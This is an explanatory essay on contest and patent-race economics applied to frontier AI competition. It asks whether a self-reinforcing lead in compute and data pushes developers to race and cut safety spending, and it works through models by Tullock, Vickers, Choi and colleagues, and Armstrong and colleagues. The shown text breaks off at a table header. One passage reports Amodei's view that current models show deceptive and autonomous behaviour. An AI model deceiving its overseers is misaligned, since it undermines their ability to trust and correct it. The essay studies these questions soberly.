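# How a self-reinforcing lead in AI compute and data affects racing and safety investment

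## A compounding lead and the standard models of a race

A few companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. These frontier developers compete for customers, researchers and whatever advantage goes to the first company to build a far more capable system. The company that is ahead can earn more, buy more computing hardware, collect more data from its users and use better models in its own research. If those gains speed up its development, its lead compounds. A compounding lead also matters for safety, because the money, hardware and staff time a developer uses to go faster could have gone into lowering the chance that its systems cause serious harm.

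People disagree about whether a compounding lead makes the race faster and less safe. Some argue that the lead makes winning more valuable, so developers divert resources from safety work to speed up. Others argue that a leader with a secure margin can take the time to be careful. Some doubt the premise and expect rivals to catch up before a lead can compound. Still others expect developers to show restraint no matter who is ahead, because a disaster with advanced AI would hurt all of them. Most of the theory behind these positions comes from economists who studied contests and patent races in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

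### How a lead could feed itself

In September 2026 the AI developers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) points out that the accord does not address how fast they develop. Countries compete too, above all the United States and China, mostly through the companies based there. A government can help these companies with money and electricity or hold them back with rules. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to competition between these two countries.

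The main input is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Gan lists three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes a developer's models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so compute used for one can't be used for the others. Data are the text, code, images and records that a model learns from in training, when a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Users contribute both fees and a record of what they asked for, what they accepted and where the model failed them.

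The most familiar loop is financial. A better model attracts paying customers. Their fees, along with money from investors who expect more such fees, pay for data centres, and the added compute trains an even better model. The loop slows a developer's research at first, because chips that are serving customers cannot do research, but it gives the developer more compute later.

Usage can also add to a lead. People use a popular model for more kinds of tasks than a less popular one, and its developer sees more of its mistakes. If records of this usage help improve the next version, more people choose it and generate more records.

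The remaining loop does not need customers. AI models can write code and help run experiments, so a developer with a better model may do its research faster and reach the next model sooner. Gan builds this loop into a scenario of an 18-month "takeoff", which starts with a model that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan assumes that the same compute yields research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, and that a developer at full speed covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months. Under these assumptions, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

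However, the lead in that example never grows when counted in months. Both developers accelerate in the same way, one a little later than the other. A lead widens in months only if being ahead makes the leader's supply of compute, data or research help grow faster than the rival's does at the same stage. Each of the loops has a link that could fail here, and whether the loops are strong enough is an empirical question.

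### The contest for a prize

Economists call a competition a contest when the players' efforts determine who gets the prize. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists research and development (R&D) as an example, along with elections, lawsuits, wars and sport. The best-known version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock's work in 1980. In its simplest form, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a firm that supplies 60 of 100 units has a 60% chance of winning. The loser does not get its effort back. The prize is how much more winning is worth to a competitor than losing.

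To make the sides unequal, one can multiply one side's effort by a number. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, cite work by Baik from 1994 as an example of this device, and Deng, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Competition among Pairwise Lottery Contests*, give both contestants such a weight. Suppose that the leader spends x, the follower spends y, and each unit of the leader's effort counts a times as much as one of the follower's. The leader then wins with probability ax/(ax + y). With a prize worth R, it chooses x to make R·ax/(ax + y) − x as large as possible, which means that it keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize. The follower reasons in the same way about y. Their two stopping points are:

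- leader: R·ay/(ax + y)² = 1
- follower: R·ax/(ax + y)² = 1

The two conditions can both hold only if x = y. Substituting this into either condition gives each firm's effort as R·a/(1 + a)².

The strong firm and the weak one spend the same amount, which *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) notes that economists call the homogeneity paradox. The leader needs extra effort less and the follower gains less from it, and under this rule the two effects reduce the firms' spending equally.

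Now give each firm 60 units of money or compute and let everything that it keeps out of the race go to safety.

| Prize (R) | Leader's advantage (a) | Leader's chance of winning | Effort of each firm | Left for safety in each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 200 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 200 | 3 | 75% | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 200 | 9 | 90% | 18 | 42 |

When the firms are equal, doubling the prize doubles what they spend on racing and cuts safety spending from 35 units to 10. Widening the gap between them lowers racing spending and leaves more for safety. At a = 9, even with the doubled prize, each firm spends less on racing than equal firms did for the original prize, and safety spending exceeds the original 35 units.

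Effort falls when competitors are so unequal that more of it hardly changes who wins, which economists call the discouragement effect. When equal firms spend 50 each for a prize of 200, one more unit of spending raises a firm's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which is worth one unit. If the leader's effort instead counts nine times as much while both still spend 50, one more unit from either firm raises its chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points. That gain is worth about 0.36 units but costs one, so both firms cut back until each spends 18.

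Doubling the prize raises each firm's effort above the original 25 units only while a is below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. At a = 9, the prize would have to grow to about 278 before the firms spent 25 each again. A compounding lead raises both R, by making victory more valuable, and a, by widening the gap between the competitors. Much of the dispute about racing and safety is over which of the two rises more.

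The last column of the table rests on the generous assumption that a firm puts its savings into safety. The contest doesn't require this, and the firm could instead serve more customers or pay its shareholders. In Gan's model of competing AI labs, safety research takes a fixed 5% of compute and customers get whatever capability research doesn't use, so a lab that races less hard does not automatically do more safety research.

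Development can also speed up when both firms spend less on it. The formula uses only the ratio of the two firms' productivity, and that ratio can reach nine because the leader has become nine times as productive or because the follower has lost eight-ninths of its productivity. When the firms were equal, they spent 50 units each and together did 100 units of work. At a ratio of nine, each spends 18. If the leader has become more productive, its 18 units do the work of 162 and the two firms together do the work of 180, so development speeds up even though both have more left for safety. If the follower has fallen back instead, their joint work drops to 20. A leader whose own AI models accelerate its research is closer to the first case, and for such a leader the table is a poor guide to the speed of development.

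### Patent races without memory

Tullock's contest does not include time. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied firms that seek the same invention, where it matters both who succeeds first and when. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets out the model in a common notation. Each firm chooses and pays for its research effort once, at the start. That effort gives it a constant monthly rate of success for as long as the search lasts. The first firm to succeed collects a profit of known size, and the others get nothing.

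A firm's chance of being first is again its own effort divided by the total effort, so the model closely resembles Tullock's contest. The expected wait for the invention is one divided by the total effort. If two firms each have a success rate of 0.1 per month, the wait averages five months, and if both double their effort, it falls to two and a half. Every firm tries harder when the invention is more valuable. When another firm joins, each of the others does a little less because its chance of winning has dropped, but the total effort rises and the invention comes sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that this competition can push research beyond the level that is best for society.

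The effect of an extra competitor on each firm's effort depends on when firms pay. Vickers contrasts Loury's model, where a firm commits all its money at the outset, with a later one by Lee and Wilde, where it pays month by month until somebody succeeds. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm raises its rate of effort when another joins. A developer that builds its own data centres is closer to Loury's case, and one that rents computing time is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

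Past effort confers no advantage in these models, which matters for the question of a compounding lead. The search is like throwing a die until a six comes up, where a player who has failed a hundred times is no more likely to succeed on the next throw than one who has just started. If e^(−z) is the probability that z units of knowledge are too little for success, then a firm that already has u units and has not yet succeeded faces the same probability, e^(−z), that another z units will be too little. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues wrote in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that with such a technology "no firm can ever pull ahead", and Vickers concluded that these models are not really models of races. They can show how a larger prize speeds up research, but not what effect a lead has, because no firm in them ever has one.

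### Races that firms run in steps

Vickers uses a running race to explain what was missing. If running hurts, and hurts more at higher speed, a runner who starts well behind may decide the effort is futile and stop trying, and the leader can then slow down. To capture this, a model has to let the players see each other's positions and respond to them.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players advancing towards a finishing line with no element of luck. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and the rival affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage. The lead needed to discourage a rival also depends on the players' characteristics. A player that values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress more efficiently can discourage its rival from a weaker position.

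Fudenberg and colleagues showed that an arbitrarily small head start can decide a race. In their example, a firm's chance of discovery depends on its accumulated experience, and one firm has started slightly earlier. Research is profitable for a firm that has the field to itself, but both firms lose money if both carry on to the end. As they gain experience, the early starter will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival. From then on the late starter would lose money by staying, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter quits at once. The result breaks down if the follower can jump ahead, for instance through a lucky intermediate discovery or because the leader learns of its rival's spending too late to respond. In these models, a follower may stay in the race without a good chance of winning if it has some chance of becoming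 the favourite.

The outcome is less abrupt when luck affects every step. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found in their main model that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar result for a two-stage race, where both firms intensify their research if the follower draws level. Vickers also analysed a tug-of-war, in which the first player to get a set number of steps ahead wins the prize. The players compete hard only when they are close, and once one has a lead, both slow down markedly but neither stops.

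These models add timing to the discouragement effect. Effort is highest while the firms are level or nearly level, and it falls once the winner is fairly clear. If a lead compounds, the early steps matter more to the outcome, so firms would probably compete harder over them. A race could therefore be most dangerous before any firm has a secure lead, and calmer afterwards. This is an inference from the logic of the step-by-step race; the original work did not prove it about AI.

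It is less certain how far real competitors behave like this. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models a firm's chance of success as depending on both its current effort and its stock of past knowledge. A firm with a large stock can rely on it and scale back its effort, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski cites the sequencing of the human genome, where Celera Genomics began as the underdog and completed a draft ahead of the public project. But the follower may work less than the leader early in the race if accumulated knowledge has increasing returns, which is roughly what people mean when they say an AI lead compounds.

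Laboratory evidence also counts against the step-by-step model. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tests Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), the stronger contestants tried harder when the match was unequal, whereas the standard Tullock model implies that both sides should ease off. The study considers whether strong contestants fail to foresee the weaker side's drop in effort, but this could explain only steady effort, not a rise. The discouragement effect therefore follows logically if players calculate well, but is less reliable as a prediction of how people behave.

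### What a compounding lead changes in these models

The two-firm example and Loury's patent race both fix the prize in advance. When a lead compounds, the winner of one round also gets a better start in the next, and the value of that start depends on how fast the gap will grow. Vickers examined a sequence of patent races between two firms and found that intense competition for customers between races could make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition could lead the two to overtake each other in turn. The prize may also differ between the competitors, since a leader has a position to defend. The single number R hides this difference in motivation, which Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues treat separately from a difference in strength.

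A patent race has a finishing line, and the argument that a follower will drop out depends on working backwards from it. AI developers release one system after another, and it is unclear whether any release will end the race. The two 2026 models of AI competition differ on whether there is an end point. In Gan's model, the end point is AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and the labs' arrival dates determine their chances of winning the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no end point, and each firm earns a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a follower always gains something by closing the gap.

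The standard models also assume that a firm's relative speed does not depend on its position. The advantage a in the contest is constant, whereas in a compounding race it would grow with the lead. Recent work only partly addresses this. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed regardless of position. Gan lets better AI speed up research but assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever a lab earns, which omits the feedback from revenue to compute. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) derives the discouragement effect for contests made up of many battles, on the condition that only the number of wins matters and not their order. This condition fails in a compounding race, because a developer that took the lead early has had longer to collect revenue and data than one that took it last month, even if both have the same number of wins. The general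 result therefore does not determine what the follower will do.

Finally, in the older models, a firm can lose only the race and the money it spent on it. Winning is safe, and nobody outside the race gets hurt. In both of the 2026 models, a disaster destroys what both the leader and the follower have at stake. A developer can therefore lose everything even if it wins, and a rival's speed can cause that loss even after the developer has stopped racing.

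## The case that a compounding lead raises the prize and takes resources from safety

The chance of losing everything in a disaster gives a developer a reason to be careful. Some argue that a compounding lead still makes the race less safe, because it also gives the developer a reason to hurry, and a developer in a hurry gives up careful work first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made an early version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at the AI developer OpenAI. They start from the premise that developing AI responsibly takes time and money, because a company has to check its data, test its systems, study their effects on society and sometimes delay or abandon a product. Delay matters more when being first is worth more, and the first company may gain patents, trade secrets and customers who find it inconvenient to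 switch. It can also secure hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce.

Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each values a higher place in the race. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its expected place improves and the others' places get worse, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that nobody had cut. In the worst case, the companies keep cutting until winning has almost no value.

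Later writers have repeated the argument with larger stakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that being first also brings the power to set industry standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to the United States and China. It warns that a race would divert time and resources from safety research, and that otherwise responsible people may cut corners if they fear the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. Among economists, Gan credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) with showing that an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of that pool into speed when it is divided among more developers.

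Askell and colleagues assume that being first gives a company only a moderate advantage, and concede that latecomers often do better. A compounding lead would strengthen their argument, because the lead would be worth more and a company would lose more by spending time on safety. They don't calculate either effect, but both are simple to work out.

### What a growing lead is worth

Suppose that the leader earns d more per year than it would as the follower. This gap changes at a steady yearly rate g, and the leader discounts future income at a yearly rate r because it would rather have money now than later. Income t years from now is then worth d·e^((g − r)t) today. If g is below r, adding up all future years gives a simple formula:

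value of the lead = d/(r − g)

Suppose a lead initially earns d = 10 a year and the discount rate r is 10%. The lead is worth 33 if that income shrinks by 20% a year, 100 if it stays constant, and 200 if it grows by 5% a year. A developer deciding how hard to compete may therefore care more about whether the lead will grow than about what it earns now.

The value rises steeply as g approaches r, reaching 1,000 at a growth rate of 9%, and at 10% or more the sum has no limit. A real prize is finite, since a leader cannot earn more than its customers can spend. Rivals may also copy its technology, a government may break it up, or a new invention may make its products obsolete. The table shows the effect of two limits. In one, the lead ends after ten years. In the other, the leader faces a steady 10% yearly risk of losing it, which has the same effect as adding 10 percentage points to the discount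 rate.

| Yearly growth of the lead | Value if it lasts for ever | Value if it ends after ten years | Value with a 10% yearly risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| 0% | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 5% | 200 | 79 | 67 |

The growing lead is worth six times as much as the fading one without a limit, and two to three times as much with either limit. Much of the extra value without a limit comes from income in the distant future, which a developer has little reason to count if it expects the market to be unrecognisable in ten years. Very fast growth still matters over a short period. Over five years, a lead that starts at 10 and grows at 50% a year is worth about 160, compared with 39 for one that holds steady.

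For governments, the gap between winner and loser may be in military power rather than profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The number depends partly on how quickly a country could turn its success into military strength. A compounding lead would presumably push it towards 1.

This formula replaces the fixed prize in the standard models. Equal firms in Tullock's contest spend in proportion to the prize, so they would spend three times as much on racing for a steady lead as for one that fades at 20% a year. Real developers may respond more weakly than the contest formula implies.

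### The price of a delay

A developer that stops to test a model may give up part of its lead and, if leads compound, whatever that part would have grown into. If leads grow at a continuous annual rate g, losing one unit of lead today means having e^(gT) fewer units after T years. At 50% a year, the loss grows to 2.7 units in two years, whereas it would shrink to 0.37 units if leads shrank at that rate.

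Suppose the size of a compounding lead will matter most in two years, perhaps because a government will then award a large contract. If a developer gives up one unit of lead for testing now, its lead at the deadline will be 2.7 units smaller. The loss falls to about 1.6 units if it waits a year, and to one unit if it waits until the end. The developer would therefore rather put the testing off. If leads fade over time instead, testing early reduces the final lead the least.

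Delaying safety research can also make it less useful. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later, more capable system, so a month of research near the beginning makes more systems safer than a month near the end.

The argument about delay also drops the assumption of memoryless search in Loury's race model, where a firm that pauses for a month loses only that month's chance of success. When past progress affects future progress, a pause can have lasting consequences.

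However, this calculation only holds if the race has a deadline. If the race never ends and income is always proportional to the lead, a unit of lead has the same endless time left to produce income whenever the developer gives it up. Losing a tenth of the lead then means losing a tenth of the prize, and adding the loss from delay to the larger prize would count the same pressure twice.

The calculation also values each unit of lead, whereas safety work usually takes time. A developer that is speeding up makes less progress in an early month than in a late one, so an early pause gives up fewer units. A month of delay loses the most value at the start only if gaps between developers grow faster than the developer's own pace.

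This condition fails in Gan's model, where compute grows on a fixed schedule. The model's equations imply that a one-month pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff postpones the end by only about 11 days, because the developer has little compute to use that month. A pause in the final month postpones the end by almost the whole month. An early pause would cause a longer delay if it also reduced the developer's revenue, and therefore its compute for the rest of the race. The case for an early rush thus depends heavily on whether being ahead lets a developer buy more compute.

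### Getting ahead early to make rivals quit

Firms may also hurry at the start to discourage their rivals, which economists call preemption. In the previous section's example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a tiny head start settled the race at once, but the firms could not choose how fast to work. In another of their examples, firms can choose their pace, but each learns of its rival's latest progress only after a delay.

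In this example, an invention takes a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost, or do nothing. A firm that falls two steps behind quits, and the leader then returns to one step per period. A firm that is one step behind may still try to catch up, because the leader cannot see the attempt in time to respond.

A larger prize can make firms start racing earlier. Suppose the invention is 12 steps away, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If the prize is 20, two firms that are level are certain to take double steps only once they are within six steps of the end. Before that, each chooses at random and may drop out. If the prize is 40, both take double steps from the start. Each firm then spends 18 for an even chance of winning 40, whereas a firm with no rival would spend only 12 and be sure of winning.

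The larger prize makes firms start the expensive sprint earlier, but only while they are close. Once one firm is two steps ahead, the larger prize has no effect on their pace. In longer races between equal firms, Fudenberg and colleagues found a burst of research, after which a single firm emerged. On average, the burst used up all the profit the winner could expect.

Leads in this example do not grow by themselves. Firms rush early because a modest gap is enough to drive the other firm out. If leads compounded, a developer might reach that gap sooner, and the first few steps would be worth even more effort. The example leaves out any danger from the invention itself, so it can explain why firms would hurry at the start but not whether they would become careless.

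### Releasing a product before testing it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a race in which two firms decide when to release AI products that may be unsafe. Neither firm knows in advance whether its own product is safe. A firm can release its product in the first of two periods, after which everyone learns whether it is safe, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to release. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. If a product causes harm, its maker pays damages and withdraws it.

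A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when a rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to the same feedback from data and AI-assisted research that could make a lead compound. They also point to switching costs, since a customer who changes to another company's AI assistant loses one that has learned their habits and preferences.

Consider the case where tests catch every unsafe product and an immediate release would lose money on average. The two firms together would then earn most if both waited. But each of them might gain customers at the other's expense by going first. Call the expected loss from an immediate release E, and let G be the expected gain from a larger market share later. There are three possible outcomes:

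- If G is greater than E, each firm releases early whatever the other does.
- If G is between E/2 and E, each firm releases early if it expects the other to do so, and waits if it expects the other to wait.
- If G is less than E/2, both firms wait.

The lower threshold is E/2 because two firms that release together share both the market and the expected loss. G is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the early firm's market share above one half and by the weight that firms put on the second period. If only one product is safe, its maker gets the whole market later anyway, so it gains nothing by releasing first.

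Suppose that each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and that a failure costs the firm twice what a safe product earns in one period. An immediate release brings in 0.6 on average but costs 0.8 in damages, so E is 0.2. Suppose also that the products are similar enough to have a 48% chance of both being safe, and that the two periods count equally.

| Market share the early firm keeps | G | What the firms do |
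|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.072 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.12 | Both wait or both release early, depending on what they expect |
| 95% | 0.216 | Both release early |

Each firm expects to earn 0.36 if both wait and 0.26 if both release early, so the rush leaves both poorer. Choi and colleagues say that fear of missing out drives the rush in the middle case. There, a firm would wait if it were sure the other would too, so a trustworthy assurance could in principle prevent the early release. At a market share of 95%, an assurance would not be enough, because each firm would do better by releasing early even if it knew the other would wait.

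Similarity between the products also makes going first more valuable. If both firms build on the same underlying technology, their products are more likely to both be safe, so the firms are more likely to end up competing for the same customers.

Firms can also have an incentive to delay release. When tests are unreliable and the products are very similar, a firm may learn more from watching its rival's release than from its own testing, while the rival bears the losses from any accident. Each firm would then like the other to go first, and sometimes neither does, even though they would earn more in total if both released at once.

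Choi and colleagues work out when each problem can arise, assuming that damages equal one period's profit, the two periods count equally, and firms agree on the more profitable outcome when two are possible. When the chance that a product is unsafe is a little over 50%, the firms may rush. At a higher risk, they may wait for each other. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference. A larger first-mover advantage can make firms rush instead of wait, but only if the risk is below two-thirds.

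This waiting hurts the firms' joint profits, but in this version of the model, society is better off when both firms wait if a disaster would do enough harm to the public. In that case, a first-mover advantage strong enough to end the waiting would make the outcome worse for society.

Making firms pay for the harm they cause helps only in part. Suppose a disaster costs society D, and consumers gain C for every unit of profit the firm earns from a safe product. A firm with no rival makes the best choice for society if it has to pay D/(1 + C). If D is 100 and C is 4, it should pay 20, a fifth of the damage, because it receives a fifth of the benefit. With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain by taking customers from the other. Higher damages could stop the rush by making E larger, but they would also keep some worthwhile products off the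 market.

Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting models that anyone can download and run. If that isn't enough, they think governments may need to regulate releases directly, based on their risk.

The model supports the claim that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases well. It is less informative about whether firms take resources away from safety, because Choi and colleagues fix the quality of the tests and leave out investment in safety, as they acknowledge. The firms also start out equal, and the early firm's advantage is a set market share in a single later period, so the model shows the effect of making it more valuable to be first but doesn't cover a lead that compounds over several rounds.

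### Whether safety work slows developers down

A larger prize takes resources from safety only if speed and safety compete for the same resources. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes they do and describes safety as "a tax on capability", because tests and gradual releases slow progress while reducing risk. Askell and colleagues assume only that the money a company spends on safety would speed up development more if spent on something else, so their argument holds even if safety work speeds up development a little.

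Even so, a developer that wants to go faster does not have to shrink its safety team. If it can borrow as much as it wants at a fixed interest rate, it can hire more people and rent more chips for capability research without cutting anything else. Safety and capability research compete for things that money cannot quickly supply, such as chips during a shortage or the attention of a few senior researchers. Time is the clearest example, because a company cannot both wait six months and release its model today. The argument that a compounding lead takes resources from safety is therefore stronger for delays than for spending.

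A more direct objection is that companies can profit from safety. Askell and colleagues accept much of this. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, accidents damage a company's reputation, and victims can sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that investment in safety is hard to separate from improvements in quality. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful. Fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. Whether they invest too much or too little in safety research depends on how its returns compare with those of other research.

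A compounding lead could even strengthen this effect. If a developer improves its models with records of how customers use them, it loses future data as well as current fees when an unreliable product drives customers away. The faster a lead grows, the more the developer loses when they leave. This applies to failures that customers notice and can avoid by switching to a competitor.

Customers cannot easily tell how likely a rare disaster is, and developers may not know either, because they do not fully understand how their models reach decisions. Many of the victims may never have bought the product.

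A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A company that cared only about profit would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the danger, although doing so would save society $10 billion in expected harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier developers are neglecting research on catastrophic risks, despite pressure from customers to prevent more ordinary failures.

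Customers, courts and regulators also take time to react. Askell and colleagues note that a company that made a sudden leap in capability could gain a huge advantage before any of them responded, and the prospect of a fine or lawsuit might do little to restrain it. A steadily compounding lead could cause a milder form of this problem if the gains from an early release grew faster than the eventual penalty.

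Experience in other industries is mixed. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, is more pessimistic, based on the car and chemical industries. This expert suspects that the pressures seen there will be stronger in AI because the winner stands to take everything.

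The rules on testing may explain much of the difference. A drug company generally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed its trials, so skipping them would not get it to market sooner. An AI developer that decides for itself when it has tested enough can, like Choi and colleagues' firms, gain market share by stopping early.

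## The case that a secure leader can afford more safety

A developer gains more by cutting its tests short when its rivals are close behind. A company that is two weeks ahead may lose first place if it tests for a month, whereas one that is a year ahead would still have an eleven-month lead. On this view, the danger comes from close races, and a wide lead gives a developer time to work on safety.

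Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has made this argument for countries. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China stayed level, almost nothing would stop either from continuing to advance. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still lead. He thought it could get such a lead either by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding China back through restrictions on sales of advanced chips. He preferred the restrictions, though he admitted that the plan might fail.

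Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and proposes policies that might extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. In a closer race, it expects companies to release models without prudent testing and governments to hesitate to impose safety rules. It also expects the lead to compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in an essay with the heading "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety".

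A single company probably has less time for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for preventing AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and the US government might secure one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of two to nine months.

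A lead helps safety only if the leader has useful safety work to do with the extra time. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a leader should save its extra time for the later stages. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety research is more valuable when done early. Both claims may hold to some extent, since early research has more time to produce benefits and later research has better material to study.

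How the leader got ahead also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which AI is safe as long as a developer's capability stays below the level it can handle safely. Safety research raises that level, while capability research moves the developer closer to it. A developer that races gives its safety researchers less time with each generation of models. Suppose two developers would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months. If one speeds up and gets there in 18, it can spend six months on safety before the other arrives. But those six months end in month 24, when it would have reached that level anyway, and it has had less time to study the earlier models. If chip restrictions instead delay its rival until month 36, the leader gains a full year for safety without hurrying. A lead gained by speeding up therefore adds much less safety than an equally long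 lead gained by delaying the rival.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company has more power to make others copy its safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### How wide the gap has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety a leader can choose without losing its lead. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which determines how fast it could go without precautions. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

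Only the winner's safety then matters. If the winner chose s = 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where enmity e measures how bad the team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a safe win by a rival as bad as a disaster.

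Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader's is greater than the next team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of a good result is then slightly less than s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it would get (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

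The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower, so it chooses

leader's safety = Δ/e (or 1 if Δ is at least e)

The chance of disaster is one minus the safety level. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.05. It would gain nothing by doing so, because it can expect a payoff of 0.05 if it lets the leader win. If the leader had chosen 0.5 instead, the follower would have raced, because it could have won with a safety level of almost 0.3. Its expected payoff would then have been almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 for losing.

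In the model, complete safety requires giving up one unit of capability. If that unit represented a year of work, Greenblatt's leads of two to nine months would correspond to gaps of about 0.17 to 0.75. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety would then range from 21% to 94%. Amodei's hypothetical country needs six months for safety and has a two-year lead, so it could reach complete safety at any level of enmity.

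In the model, races with more teams are also more dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams racing alone.

The follower's enmity is the only enmity that limits how safe the leader can be, so a careful leader has a reason to make defeat less painful for its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose that the winner gives away half and that the firms like these causes enough that seeing the money go there is only 20% as bad as a disaster. In the example above, the promise lowers the effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the leader's safety from 25% to 45%. Although the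 leader gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 because it is more likely to have a prize at all, and the follower gains too. The promise is difficult to enforce, since a company that won such a race might become powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit to enforce it.

### A compounding lead changes both numbers

A compounding lead widens the gap (Δ), which raises the leader's safety. It also makes losing worse, because a team that falls behind can expect to fall further behind, and this raises enmity (e) and lowers the leader's safety. Since safety equals Δ/e, a compounding lead makes the race safer only if the gap grows by a larger factor than enmity does.

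Enmity depends on what the competitors expect, so it can jump as soon as they realise that leads will compound, while the gap takes time to grow. In the table, one leader has a steady gap of 0.2 and faces an enmity of 0.4. The other starts with the same gap, which grows by 50% a year, but faces an enmity of 0.8 from the start.

| Year in which the race ends | Safety with a steady lead | Gap with a compounding lead | Safety with a compounding lead |
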